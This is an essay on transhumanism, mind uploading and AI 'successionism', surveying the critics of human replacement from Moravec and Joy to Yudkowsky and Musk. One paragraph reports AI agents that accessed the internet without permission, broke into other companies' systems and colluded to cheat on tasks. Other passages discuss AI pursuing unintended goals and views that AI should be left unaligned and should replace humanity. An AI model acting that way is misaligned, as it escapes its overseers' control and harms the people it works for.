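# Digitised minds and AI successors: would they continue humanity or replace it?

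## Enhancement, uploading and AI successors: the proposals and the question

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. It is also a mostly American movement with strong ties to Silicon Valley technology companies. The anthropologist Farman (2022) writes in *Transhumanism* that its members say openly that the present form of our species is not the final one. They expect the next form to be the posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. Such a being might never age, might think far better than the cleverest person alive, or might find its way by echolocation as bats do.

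The phrase "descended from or made by" covers very different beings. A child with edited genes has human parents, a thinking machine has human engineers, and a computer program copied from one person's brain falls somewhere between the two. Each could count as posthuman, and someone who longs for one of them may dread another.

### Three routes

The most gradual route is enhancement, which changes bodies and brains step by step with drugs, gene editing, implants or replacement parts. In a 2023 Salon essay, the philosopher Émile Torres describes a case in which people use genetic engineering to create a new species of posthumans within one or two generations. Members of this species might also build further technology into their bodies. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024), a philosophy chapter on transhumanism and related ideas, reports that transhumanists compare the change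 from human to posthuman with the change from ape to human, in which the same kind of thing moves along one continuous scale. On that view, no one could identify the year when humans became posthuman.

Enhancement can mean changing people who are already alive or editing embryos. An adult who takes an anti-ageing drug, then gets a new heart, then a memory implant, lives through every change and remembers the earlier ones. Editing embryos produces enhanced children but does not change their parents, who die as they would have anyway.

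Uploading means copying the working structure of a particular brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Technicians would preserve the brain well enough to keep its fine structure, record its cells and their connections, and write a program that reproduces how they work together. Nobody has done this with a human brain, but some people are preparing for it. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up with a startup called Nectome to have his brain preserved for later uploading. The plan depends on the idea, which Farman puts at the centre of transhumanism, that a mind is fundamentally information. If that is right, a mind should run as well on silicon as in a brain, and it could run in several copies at once.

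The remaining route is to build an AI from scratch, without copying anyone's brain. Torres gives the example of ChatGPT, a neural network that exists on its own and was never a person. An AI successor is an AI of this kind that takes over humanity's place in the world. ChatGPT has not done that, but a successor could come from the same line of engineering. Systems like it learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they absorb a good deal of human culture. The roboticist Hans Moravec, an early enthusiast, thought of such machines as humanity's children.

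A digital mind is a computer system with a mind. Uploads and AIs built from scratch would both qualify if they had minds. Farman reports a shorthand that groups them together, in which "carbon-based" transhumanism improves living bodies, while "silicon-based" transhumanism is about mind, computation and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The shorthand is useful for sorting technologies but less useful for questions about continuation, because it puts a copy of a particular person in the same category as an AI that was not copied from anyone.

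| Route | Body | Brain pattern | Memories | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement of a living adult | Yes, altered | Yes, altered by degrees | Yes | Yes |
| Gene editing of descendants | New bodies of human descent | New brains of human descent | None from the parents | Yes, by upbringing |
| Uploading | No | A copy | A copy | Yes, through the copied memories |
| AI built from scratch | No | No | No one's own | Only what it learns from human records |

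The table shows what would carry over physically. "A copy" means that a computer would hold the same pattern that a brain once held. People dispute whether the person would carry over too, and the physical facts alone do not decide it. An upload might have a robot body or a simulated one, but that body would be new, and the old one would be gone or left behind.

### Transhumanists, successionists and critical posthumanists

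A transhumanist need not want machines to replace humanity. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, wants to live for ever in an altered biological body. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* that Torres discusses, he called for technology that would let people transform their hearts, minds and entire bodies. Asked about uploading, he said "I'd rather have my body" and that he did not want a mere program that simulated him. When the interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for some time before saying yes. The hesitation drew attention, but Torres, a critic of Thiel, finds no sign that he wants autonomous AIs to replace people.

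Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition by the journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote in Vox that AI successionists think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Two of the view's better-known advocates are the computer scientist Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella, who hosted a symposium on the "worthy successor" in San Francisco in June 2025. A successionist need not care whether anyone is uploaded, because a good enough AI could take humanity's place even if no human had turned into it.

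The two camps can even disagree about whether to align AI, that is, to make its goals and conduct fit what humans intend or value. Many transhumanists, in Torres's account, want an aligned superintelligence because it could help them merge with machines, upload their minds and become posthuman. Successionists, as Samuel defines them, think it wrong to align AI with human values at all, since AIs might become our moral superiors. Torres calls this a dispute within one family of views, "pro-extinctionism". *Call for Abstracts* (Torres, 2025) defines pro-extinctionism as the view that artificial general intelligence "or some other form of 'posthuman'" ought to replace our species. The term therefore includes people who hope to become posthuman themselves, whereas successionism, as used here, is only about AI.

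Critical posthumanism shares little more than a word with these proposals. It is a school in the humanities that questions the idea of a separate, sovereign human subject, and it has no plan to build successors. It criticises humanism, which Farman describes as the tradition that sets humans apart from the rest of nature by their reason and their freedom to make their own laws. Critics of that tradition object that its supposedly universal human left out women and colonised peoples, and that treating humans as an exception to nature encouraged people to plunder it.

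The word "posthumanism" causes confusion because it can mean either talk about posthumans or thought that comes after humanism. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) uses the second meaning and attributes to transhumanism the story in which humans turn into something superior. In his school, a posthuman may need no technology. He reads the theorist Rosi Braidotti as saying that people who never counted as fully human may already be posthuman in a political sense. Herbrechter wants humans to give up the claim to be exceptional, but he also says they have a special responsibility not to "argue themselves out of the picture", as a successionist would more or less have them do.

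### Who steers, and who is left

"Handing the world to AI" can mean control succession, in which humans still exist but no longer steer the future. It can also mean experiential succession, in which humans no longer exist and AIs are the only beings whose lives matter.

Control succession comes in degrees. At the mild end, a country might give much of its administration to AIs that no one can bribe, while its citizens still choose what the administration is for. Few people would call that the end of human control. At the far end, AIs acting on their own judgement would decide the world's direction and how each person should live, leaving people no say even in their private lives. It is hard to draw a line between the two. A parliament that always takes an AI's advice still has its formal powers, but it is not obvious that it still governs.

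A plan called "AI 2040" is a current example well along that scale. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, it describes a future in which people willingly hand "all the power" to trustworthy superintelligent AIs, which then build a utopia for them. Torres is attacking the plan, but even in this hostile description humans live on, possibly very well, though they are no longer in charge.

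Elon Musk's remark of October 2026 is harder to classify. He wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, among others Torres cites, took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines. Musk may have meant that, but his post describes only what would count as success for humans, not what would happen to them afterwards. It is compatible both with human extinction and with humans living on comfortably for a long time.

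Unlike control succession, experiential succession also assumes that the AIs have experiences. A machine could run the world without feeling anything. If humans and animals were gone and the remaining machines felt nothing, things could not go well or badly for anyone, and it would be a mistake to call the result a succession of any kind of life.

Torres also divides the proposals by what would happen to ordinary humans once posthumans exist. Torres breaks the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming a new posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. On the coexistence view, posthumans or AIs should come into being but live alongside ordinary humans, while on the replacement view they should take the place of ordinary humans. People on both sides can agree about all of the technology and disagree only about whether ordinary humans should still exist.

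Torres, who now campaigns against the movement, belonged to it from 2009 to 2019 (Torres 2026, *The Media Is Failing Us*). Torres also thinks that coexistence would not last, and therefore classifies some people as pro-extinctionist even though they have never said that humans should die out. One is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written about modified biology and about uploads that might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should end. But a prediction that coexistence will fail is not evidence that people who support coexistence secretly want it to fail. The definitions of the two views are useful without this accusation.

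These two divisions overlap only partly. Someone can hold the coexistence view and welcome control succession, if they want posthumans to run everything while ordinary people live among them undisturbed. Experiential succession, by contrast, leaves no humans to coexist with. A world in which everybody uploads is harder to classify. No biological humans remain, so ordinary humans have been replaced, and most supporters of the plan would accept that description. Whether experiential succession has also taken place depends on whether the uploads are still human beings, only running on computers. Someone who thinks they are will conclude that the population has moved to computers, while someone who thinks they are not will conclude that humanity has died out and left detailed records of itself.

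### The question

People who agree that human extinction would be terrible may mean different things by "human". Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, contrasts a narrow use of the word, which covers only *Homo sapiens*, with a broad one from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which also covers any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they are a different species or not biological. On the narrow use, even the gene-edited species of the Salon example would not count as human. On the broad use, an AI built from scratch might count, if it mattered morally as much as we do and could properly be called our descendant.

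Transhumanists claim to continue humanity, but they also predict something that sounds much more like replacing it. Farman finds them arguing that humans have always evolved together with their tools, so a human merged with a machine is only a more complex stage of an old history. He also finds them predicting a radical break, after which superior machine intelligence becomes an independent force and humans are obsolete.

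The question is which of these outcomes would continue humanity, which would replace it, and whether either would be progress. "Continue" can apply to one person or to all of us. For a person, the issue is numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two new coins from one mint may be exactly alike but are still two coins, and an upload might stand in that relation to the person whose brain it copies. Humanity can continue without the survival of any particular member, as it has outlived everyone born in the eighteenth century. Nor would one person's survival as an upload show whether humanity had survived.

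Deciding whether digitised minds or AI successors would continue humanity also doesn't settle whether they would be progress. One person might accept that uploads would continue humanity but still think the change dreadful. Another might call an AI successor the best thing that could happen, even while granting that it would replace humanity completely and keep nothing of us except some of our books.

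## How early critics and AI-risk advocates came to oppose replacement

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University argued in detail that people could move their minds into computers and that robots would in time succeed the human race as its offspring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought similar ideas to a much larger public. Much of the later opposition to replacement began as a response to one or both of them.

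### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec described his method of uploading as a story about a surgical operation. It fills only two pages of the book, as *Pattern Identity*, an essay on uploading, notes, but people have been retelling it ever since. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, and the philosophy blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009) give most of the steps:

1. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull under local anaesthetic, so that the patient stays awake, and lays its hand on the surface of the brain.
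2. Sensors in the fingertips record the electrical and chemical activity of the exposed cells, and a computer writes a simulation that reproduces it.
3. The patient presses a button that lets the simulation take over from those cells, and compares the two. If nothing feels different, it should not matter which of them is in control.
4. The surgeon removes the layer of cells and connects the simulation to the tissue underneath.
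5. The surgeon repeats this, layer by layer, until the skull is empty and the hand rests deep in the brainstem.
6. The surgeon lifts out its hand. The abandoned body dies, and the simulation wakes up in a new robot body.

The story is persuasive mostly because of the button. No step looks like a death, and the patient approves each one before it becomes permanent. But this test is limited because the simulation itself does more and more of the judging as the operation goes on, and a good simulation would report that all was well whether or not the patient had survived. Strout thought it was a neat idea with complications that "boggle the mind".

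In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec allows readers to treat the uploading operation as a thought experiment, but he considers it a real and "highly desirable" possibility. He is certain that superintelligent machines will overtake people in every area, and he thinks people will miss all the interesting developments unless they join the machines. He therefore sees uploading as a way for individuals to keep up with a takeover that would happen anyway.

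Moravec (1989) made a separate argument about humanity as a whole in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*. Darwinian evolution spent at least three billion years accumulating, by trial and error, the information in DNA that builds a human body. It eventually produced nervous systems that can learn. Moravec calls learning "a faster kind of evolution" because it stores information in connections between cells, which can change within a lifetime. People also teach one another, so that much of what makes a modern human being comes from culture rather than genes. Moravec argues that machines can carry culture too. Once they can design and build their own successors, they will no longer need the human society that produced them, and the inheritance will pass down through them. In the book's prologue, these machines eventually leave to seek their fortunes while "we, their aged parents,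 silently fade away".

The history of DNA and learning might show that robots would be our cultural descendants, but it doesn't show that humanity should make way for them as parents do for their children. Parents make way because they are going to die in any case, but a species has no fixed lifespan. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has no more than a hundred years left.

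The two arguments are also in tension. Moravec believed that a person is a pattern and a process, whatever machinery runs it: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." That should make an upload immortal. But he also thought that uploads would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors, until their present memories and interests survived at best in an archive. By his own account, even people who uploaded would eventually fade away. He concluded that uploading was only a "temporary defense" against the worst aspects of personal death, and that its main benefit was to "temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans".

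Kurzweil offered a warmer version in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He predicted that people would live ever more closely with machine intelligence, until scanners could copy their brains and let them go on living in robotic form, with backups. Moravec often wrote of children who leave us behind, while Kurzweil preferred to say "we will be software". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, treat the two men as the main sources of one movement. Both expected computer hardware to improve exponentially, AI to match humans and then quickly surpass them, and people to stay competitive only by merging with machines. They also expected the resulting civilisation to spread across the universe, which Moravec called a "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil described as the universe "waking up".

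Geraci traces the structure of this story to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The believer feels trapped in a failing body, history approaches a radical break, and a glorious new world opens to people who are no longer mortal. The resemblance may help explain why the story appeals to people, but a prediction with religious origins can still come true, so the critics needed other arguments against it.

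### Weizenbaum, Joy and Lanier

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to part of what Moravec would later write. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in the program, and more alarmed that some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients. He wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) in response.

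Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might become intelligent in some sense. But he argued that human intelligence grows out of having a body, being a helpless child and depending on other people, and that a machine without that history would be alien to us however clever it became. It could not face human problems in human terms. He therefore concluded that we ought not to give computers certain jobs even if they can do them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought that a society which believed this had already misunderstood what a judge is for. He objected most strongly to projects that would put a computer in a role calling for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", which he called "obscene".

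This is an objection to control succession, and it barely addresses whether a copied person survives. Weizenbaum lived to see the bolder proposals. The documentary *Plug & Pray*, released in 2010, two years after his death, presents his doubts about them alongside Kurzweil's hopes.

Bill Joy's objection grew out of a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in 1998. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went home with part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and it disturbed him that someone whose record he respected thought they were close. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000.

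Much of the essay is about danger. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because their products could copy themselves and because a small group might be able to do enormous harm with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. He wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous, a policy he called relinquishment. But he also answered Moravec on whether robots would be our descendants. Joy asked how likely we would be to remain ourselves, or even human, if we downloaded ourselves into our technology. He thought a robotic existence would probably not be like a human one in any sense we understand, and that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

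Joy gave little argument for this last claim, and people could reasonably reject it, since a robot raised on human books and conversation would have inherited something from humans. But he did see clearly how much depended on the word "children". Parents forgive a great deal in their children, including being outlived by them, and someone who calls a machine a child is asking people to forgive the machine in the same way.

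Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that Joy was frightened of the wrong thing. His essay "One Half of a Manifesto", which the online magazine *Edge* published later in 2000, attacks a set of beliefs he named "cybernetic totalism", including the beliefs that people are no more than patterns of information and that subjective experience either does not exist or does not matter much. These two beliefs are close to the premises that make Moravec's operation look harmless. Lanier rejected them and the forecast as well. He pointed out that hardware was improving exponentially but software was not. Large programs remained brittle and full of errors, and he saw no reason to expect faster chips to turn them into minds.

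Lanier also worried about what the belief does to the people who hold it. When someone judges a machine intelligent after talking to it, the machine may have become smarter, or the person may have lowered their standards, which Lanier suspected happened often. He held that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility", since particular people built the machine and set it running, whatever it does. His argument from brittle programs is weak in 2026, when software writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but his point about responsibility does not depend on it. The title of a *StarTalk* podcast episode that Pangambam (2026) transcribed, "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)", suggests that Lanier has kept to this theme.

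Joy and Lanier both criticised Kurzweil's forecast, but on incompatible grounds. Joy's case for giving up research is urgent only if the machines Kurzweil predicted are possible, while Lanier thought that taking such machines so seriously was part of the problem.

### Rubin and the "extinctionists"

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis in spring 2003, Charles Rubin argued against a group he called the "extinctionists": Moravec, Kurzweil, and Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who wrote *Beyond Humanity*. Other people had predicted the end of humanity, but Rubin was struck by these four writers' "wholehearted advocacy of that result".

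Rubin assumes for the sake of argument that the technology works, because calling it impossible would mean betting that we know the limits of human ingenuity, and nobody does. He starts with Kurzweil's claim that "we will be software" and asks who "we" are. Moravec had argued that the body cannot matter much, because it changes greatly over a lifetime without our losing our identity. Rubin replies that those changes matter a great deal. A person of 45 differs from the same person at 16 in vigour, longings and duties, partly because of living in an ageing body. A machine that thought far faster, forgot nothing and sensed the world through different organs would differ from its original much more than that. The closest comparison he can find is between an adult and the baby the adult once was, whom the adult knows only from photographs and what other people say.

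Rubin's comparison is a strange choice, because most people believe they really were that baby, and few think that growing up killed it. He has shown that an upload might change beyond recognition, but not that the person would be gone.

Rubin's next argument is stronger, and it applies to AI successors as well as uploads. He says the new world would contain minds very different from ours, and we would have no way of knowing what they would count as good. The extinctionists can only make that world sound attractive by describing things humans want, such as health, pleasure and endless life, and we want these because of biological limits that the machines would not have. Moravec imagined his machines bringing the dead back to life, but Rubin asks why they would bother, since love and curiosity "are human characteristics". He suggests imagining one of our lemur-like ancestors set down in a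 modern city. It would be terrified, and it has more in common with us than we would have with the machines.

Rubin considers the reply that something human would persist in the machines, as some people believe a "reptilian brain" persists in us. He answers that evolution builds new parts on top of old ones because it cannot plan. Machines that redesign themselves can discard any part, and the extinctionists have written whole books listing the faults of human nature. This seems right about what the machines could do, but it doesn't settle what they would do, since people can also plan and still keep many old things they could throw away.

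If we cannot understand the machines' world well enough to call it good, we cannot call it bad either, and this is a problem for Rubin's whole argument. He sometimes says only that that world's superiority is "an open question", which his premises support. At other times he calls the extinctionist vision "a dangerous delusion", which needs more support than they give. He can fairly say that nobody should give up a world they know to be partly good for one they cannot judge at all.

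Rubin also rejects the claim that evolution requires replacement. Moravec had hoped that the machines would treat us as parents, but Rubin sees no evolutionary reason why they would not treat us as "prey" instead. He points out that Kurzweil himself expected about half the robot world's computing power to go to security, which does not suggest a peaceful place. In any case, he argues, no theory of evolution contains an obligation to commit suicide. He also asks whether the engineers have a Chinese peasant or an African tribesman in mind when they say what "we" will become, a question they had hardly raised themselves. He thinks that, at best, they foresee a world that people like themselves would like.

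If humans are only a passing arrangement of matter, he writes, it becomes "rank 'speciesism'" to think that we deserve better than other extinct species. He meant this as a summary of where his opponents' view leads. The idea became famous later because, by several accounts, Larry Page said much the same thing at a party twelve years afterwards as his own view.

### De Garis and the coming war

Hugo de Garis spent the 1990s trying to build artificial brains. He was not a critic of replacement, but in *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", would divide humanity and lead late in this century to a war that would kill billions. He named the two sides Cosmists and Terrans. Cosmists want to build artilects because they think it would be magnificent and the next step in evolution. Terrans want to prevent it because no one could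 rule out in advance that artilects would decide to exterminate humans. He also described a third group, who would try to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their brains.

De Garis was a Cosmist. He admitted to being torn and described the Terrans' fear as reasonable, but he chose the machines and worked to bring them about, even though he expected them to cause a catastrophe. He had told the *New York Times Magazine* in 1999 that humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution. Geraci and Robinson accordingly list him among the popular writers who contributed to Moravec's and Kurzweil's movement.

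His Terrans oppose building artilects even if the chance of extermination is small, because the people exposed to that risk would not be the ones choosing to take it. They need not believe that artilects would lack minds or would probably be cruel. None of the critics so far had put this position quite so starkly.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky began much closer to the Cosmists than his later reputation suggests. As a teenager in the late 1990s, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, even if humanity did not survive it. In a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008, he reconstructed his reasoning with some embarrassment. He had thought that if anything was really worth doing, a mind much better than ours would find out what it was and do it, and that if nothing was, we would lose nothing that mattered by building the mind anyway. He concluded that building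 it was right either way, and that if it then got rid of us, it would presumably have a good reason.

The flaw in this argument is the assumption that a machine that discovers what is right will do it. A chess program can become the best player in the world without coming to care whether its opponents enjoy the game, because skill at reaching a goal is separate from the choice of goal. A superintelligence might fully understand human morality and treat it as a fact about humans that has no bearing on its own aims. It would then pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, perhaps by accident, and humans would be an obstacle to those goals.

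By his own account, Yudkowsky took several years to accept this fully. He helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligence. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) already argued that designers must deliberately give such a machine friendly goals and make sure it keeps them. He later concluded that his earlier plan might have killed everyone if it had succeeded. The shift moved him from something like successionism to the centre of the campaign against uncontrolled AI. He objected to handing the future to a mind whose goals nobody had got right, but he did not adopt any of Rubin's premises, such as that bodies are sacred or that a copied mind is a dead one. He remained a transhumanist, and his 2007 essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism" argues that if it is good to save a child's life, it is also good to extend the life of someone aged 120.

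Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic about getting them right. A year after he and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) reviewed the intervening events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pointing to AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet without permission in the spring and summer of 2026, broke into other companies' systems and worked together to cheat on their tasks. The agents were not trying to replace anybody, so the incidents better support the narrower claim that capable systems can pursue goals their makers never intended.

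### Page, Musk and the bootloader

By 2015 the dispute had reached people with the money to act on it. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party, Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist", someone who preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk answered that he was pro-human and liked humanity, according to a *Business Insider* report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). Google then owned DeepMind, one of the strongest AI laboratories in the world.

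Page's side of the argument is known mostly from other people. In Truthdig, Torres attributes to him a statement that calls the coming of digital life "natural and desirable", as a further stage in how the cosmos evolves, and predicts that things will almost certainly go well if people leave digital minds free. The wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument and summarised it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The summary may be fair, but it leaves open how far Page had thought through what would happen to people. Tegmark is clearer about the charge of speciesism. In his account, Page objected to treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon and not carbon.

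Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created in the Image* (2026) reports that Musk retold the story on 1 December 2026 on the podcast *God Coded*, whose host, Liel Leibovitz, was asking him about AI and the value of human consciousness. In Musk's account, as translated in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he and Page had discussed AI many times, often when Musk was staying at Page's house. At the party, in the Napa Valley, Musk said that humans must still exist in the future and that machine consciousness alone would not be enough. When Page called him a speciesist, Musk asked Page which team he was on. Musk says that this was the last straw, and that he set up OpenAI so that at least one major laboratory would care whether humanity survived. The account is one party's recollection eleven years after the quarrel, and it explains his own conduct in a flattering way.

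Musk's concern had begun earlier. Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine, dates it to 2012, when Musk told Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about his plan to settle Mars as insurance against a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars, and Musk had no answer. On 3 August 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable.

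Musk's later posts repeated the bootloader image without the regret. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be a biological bootloader, leaving out the "hope" and "unfortunately" of his earlier wording. On 5 October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a biological bootloader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described this as recasting his old warning while he continued to speak of the dangers. Geoffrey Miller, in a post that Torres reproduces, thought that Musk had finally torn off his mask, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to be claiming that we are building a successor species.

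The post is too short to settle what Musk now believes, but he said more in the same months. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that within ten years humans would no longer be in charge of the world (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). On 20 October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the threat to human existence remains but that no one person can stop the race, according to 虎嗅网's translation of the conversation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He did not think humans could keep control of machines vastly cleverer than themselves, and suggested they might live like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, with the machines watching from a distance. As a safeguard, he proposed building AI that seeks the truth and is curious about everything, in the hope that it will find human civilisation too interesting to destroy.

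In 2003, Rubin had mentioned reservations where surviving humans would live, as part of the extinctionists' story. His remark about curiosity is also relevant to Musk's plan. If curiosity is a human trait, a machine will be curious only if someone succeeds in making it so. Even then, it may be interested in us without wishing us well, just as scientists can be curious about mice without wishing them well.

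In the December interview Musk rejected the idea that humans should give way to digital intelligence. He expects it to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But he said nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans are adaptable and resilient, at least on Earth. He therefore thought humans should remain as a last backstop for digital intelligence. He would most like a future like the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where very powerful machines look after people and help them flourish.

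These statements put Musk closer to accepting control succession than to welcoming human extinction. He expects humans to lose control but wants them to continue to exist. The backstop argument only weakly supports that wish, because it justifies keeping humans only for their usefulness to the machines and would no longer apply once the machines proved robust. His preference for Banks's future is better evidence of what he wants. Gary Marcus fears that Musk is ready to replace people. Musk's statements don't go that far, but they have changed a great deal since 2014.

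### Four objections and two camps

The opponents were often making different complaints. The following table groups them and shows what it would take to answer each one.

| Objection | Who raised it | What it counts against | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy is not us | Joy, Rubin | Uploading | A good reason to think that people survive it |
| Machines lack what matters | Weizenbaum, Lanier | Uploads and AI successors | Evidence that machines have experience and understand human concerns |
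| Nobody consented | Rubin, Torres | Any replacement | Agreement from the people affected |
| The machines' values would be wrong | Yudkowsky, Musk, Rubin | AI successors above all | Success in giving machines good goals |

Someone can consistently accept one of these objections and reject the others. Yudkowsky fears a machine because it would be good at getting what it wants, whether or not it feels anything. Lanier thought it was dangerous to treat machines as if they could want things. The objection about copies does not apply to an AI built from scratch, because such an AI is not supposed to be any particular person.

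Unlike the other objections, the objection about consent would remain however much the machines improved. A successor could be conscious, kind and wiser than any human and still have no right to take the world from people who wanted to keep it. Rubin only hinted at this with his peasant and tribesman. Torres makes it explicit in *Truthdig*, noting that most pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour human extinction want it to be voluntary, whereas the AI takeover that others want could bring it about against everyone's will.

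These differences help separate two camps that both oppose replacement. Rubin rejects the transhumanist aim itself. He thinks love, courage and charity are inseparable from being finite, and he wants "a truly human, rather than post-human, progress" that relieves hardship and leaves people as they are. Torres is in the same camp, and reserves the word "humanist" for people who oppose any posthuman replacing or marginalising our species within the next few centuries or millennia. Joy and Lanier are close to this camp, though Joy asked people to abandon particular technologies and Lanier attacked a way of thinking about people. Weizenbaum's book came before the movement and was about jobs that machines should not do.

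Yudkowsky and Musk belong to the other camp, which welcomes far-reaching changes to human beings but objects to machines that would leave no humans, or nothing that humans value. Musk's company Neuralink aims to connect human brains to computers, which Torres regards as a big step towards the posthuman. Torres concludes that Musk and Page agree on nearly everything important, because Musk worries only about what will replace us, not about whether we will be replaced. On this view, Musk is himself an extinctionist, so his talk of humanists fighting extinctionists is misleading.

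Torres draws this conclusion too quickly. Musk told Page that he wanted humans to exist in the future, and he said so again in 2026. People with brain implants might still consider themselves human, and most other people might agree. Torres's forecast that coexistence would fail is no better evidence of what Musk wants than of what Amodei wants. But Torres has a point about the transhumanists who oppose replacement. They accept that humanity may change beyond recognition, so they need to explain why a future of altered people would be acceptable and a future of admirable machines would not.

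Alexander considers this problem in his Astral Codex Ten essay but does not settle it. He would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals rather than one hive, cared about art, science and philosophy for their own sake, and did not take over by force. He thinks AI seems on course to consist of separate individuals, and that some curiosity would come with almost any goal, but he does not expect an AI to which he would gladly hand the future unless people work to make one.

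He also doubts that people could keep up with the machines by merging with them, as Moravec, Kurzweil and Musk all proposed. He observes that people have not merged with their swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could have implanted a sword in someone's arm long ago. Merging with an AI would be much harder than adding a calculator to the brain, and might require rewiring so much of the brain that little of the person remained. Merging might not help for long either. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong human player working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but the programs then improved until the human had nothing to add.

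## Whether an uploaded person survives

Alexander worries that little of a person might remain after merging with an AI. This worry applies even more to uploading, because none of the brain remains. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) splits the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be me. He calls a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache.

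Suppose an upload of a woman called Anna wakes up, greets her sister by name and asks about the dog. The upload may be only a program that produces the right words without being conscious. It may be somebody who has Anna's memories but began to exist that morning. Or it may be Anna. Her sister could not tell which by talking to it. Even proof that the upload was conscious would not show that it was Anna, since a twin with a brain exactly like hers would also be conscious but would be someone else.

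### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's main argument that uploads would be conscious assumes that an artificial part could do exactly what a neuron does, taking in the same signals and sending out the same ones. He assumes the same for anything else in the brain that matters. If neurons do something that no computer can compute, the argument cannot start. Moravec's robot surgeon worked layer by layer, but here tiny machines replace one neuron at a time:

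1. Each new part does just what the old neuron did, so the patient's behaviour never changes, including what the patient says about their own experience.
2. By the time the last neuron has gone, consciousness has vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
3. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because a single neuron, or a piece of one, would then make the difference between full experience and none.
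4. It is unlikely to fade, because at some stage the patient would be seeing in black and white, say, while sincerely believing that colours looked as bright as ever.
5. So consciousness probably stays, and the fully artificial brain is conscious.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. He thinks simulating a conscious system would produce real consciousness, just as a simulated computer really computes, even though a simulated storm is not wet.

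Critics mostly attack step 4. As with the button in Moravec's story, the patient's report that nothing has changed is no evidence that this is true, because step 1 guarantees that the patient will say so. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to notice what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. The patient with artificial neurons would have no such failures, and so might not notice that their mind was shrinking.

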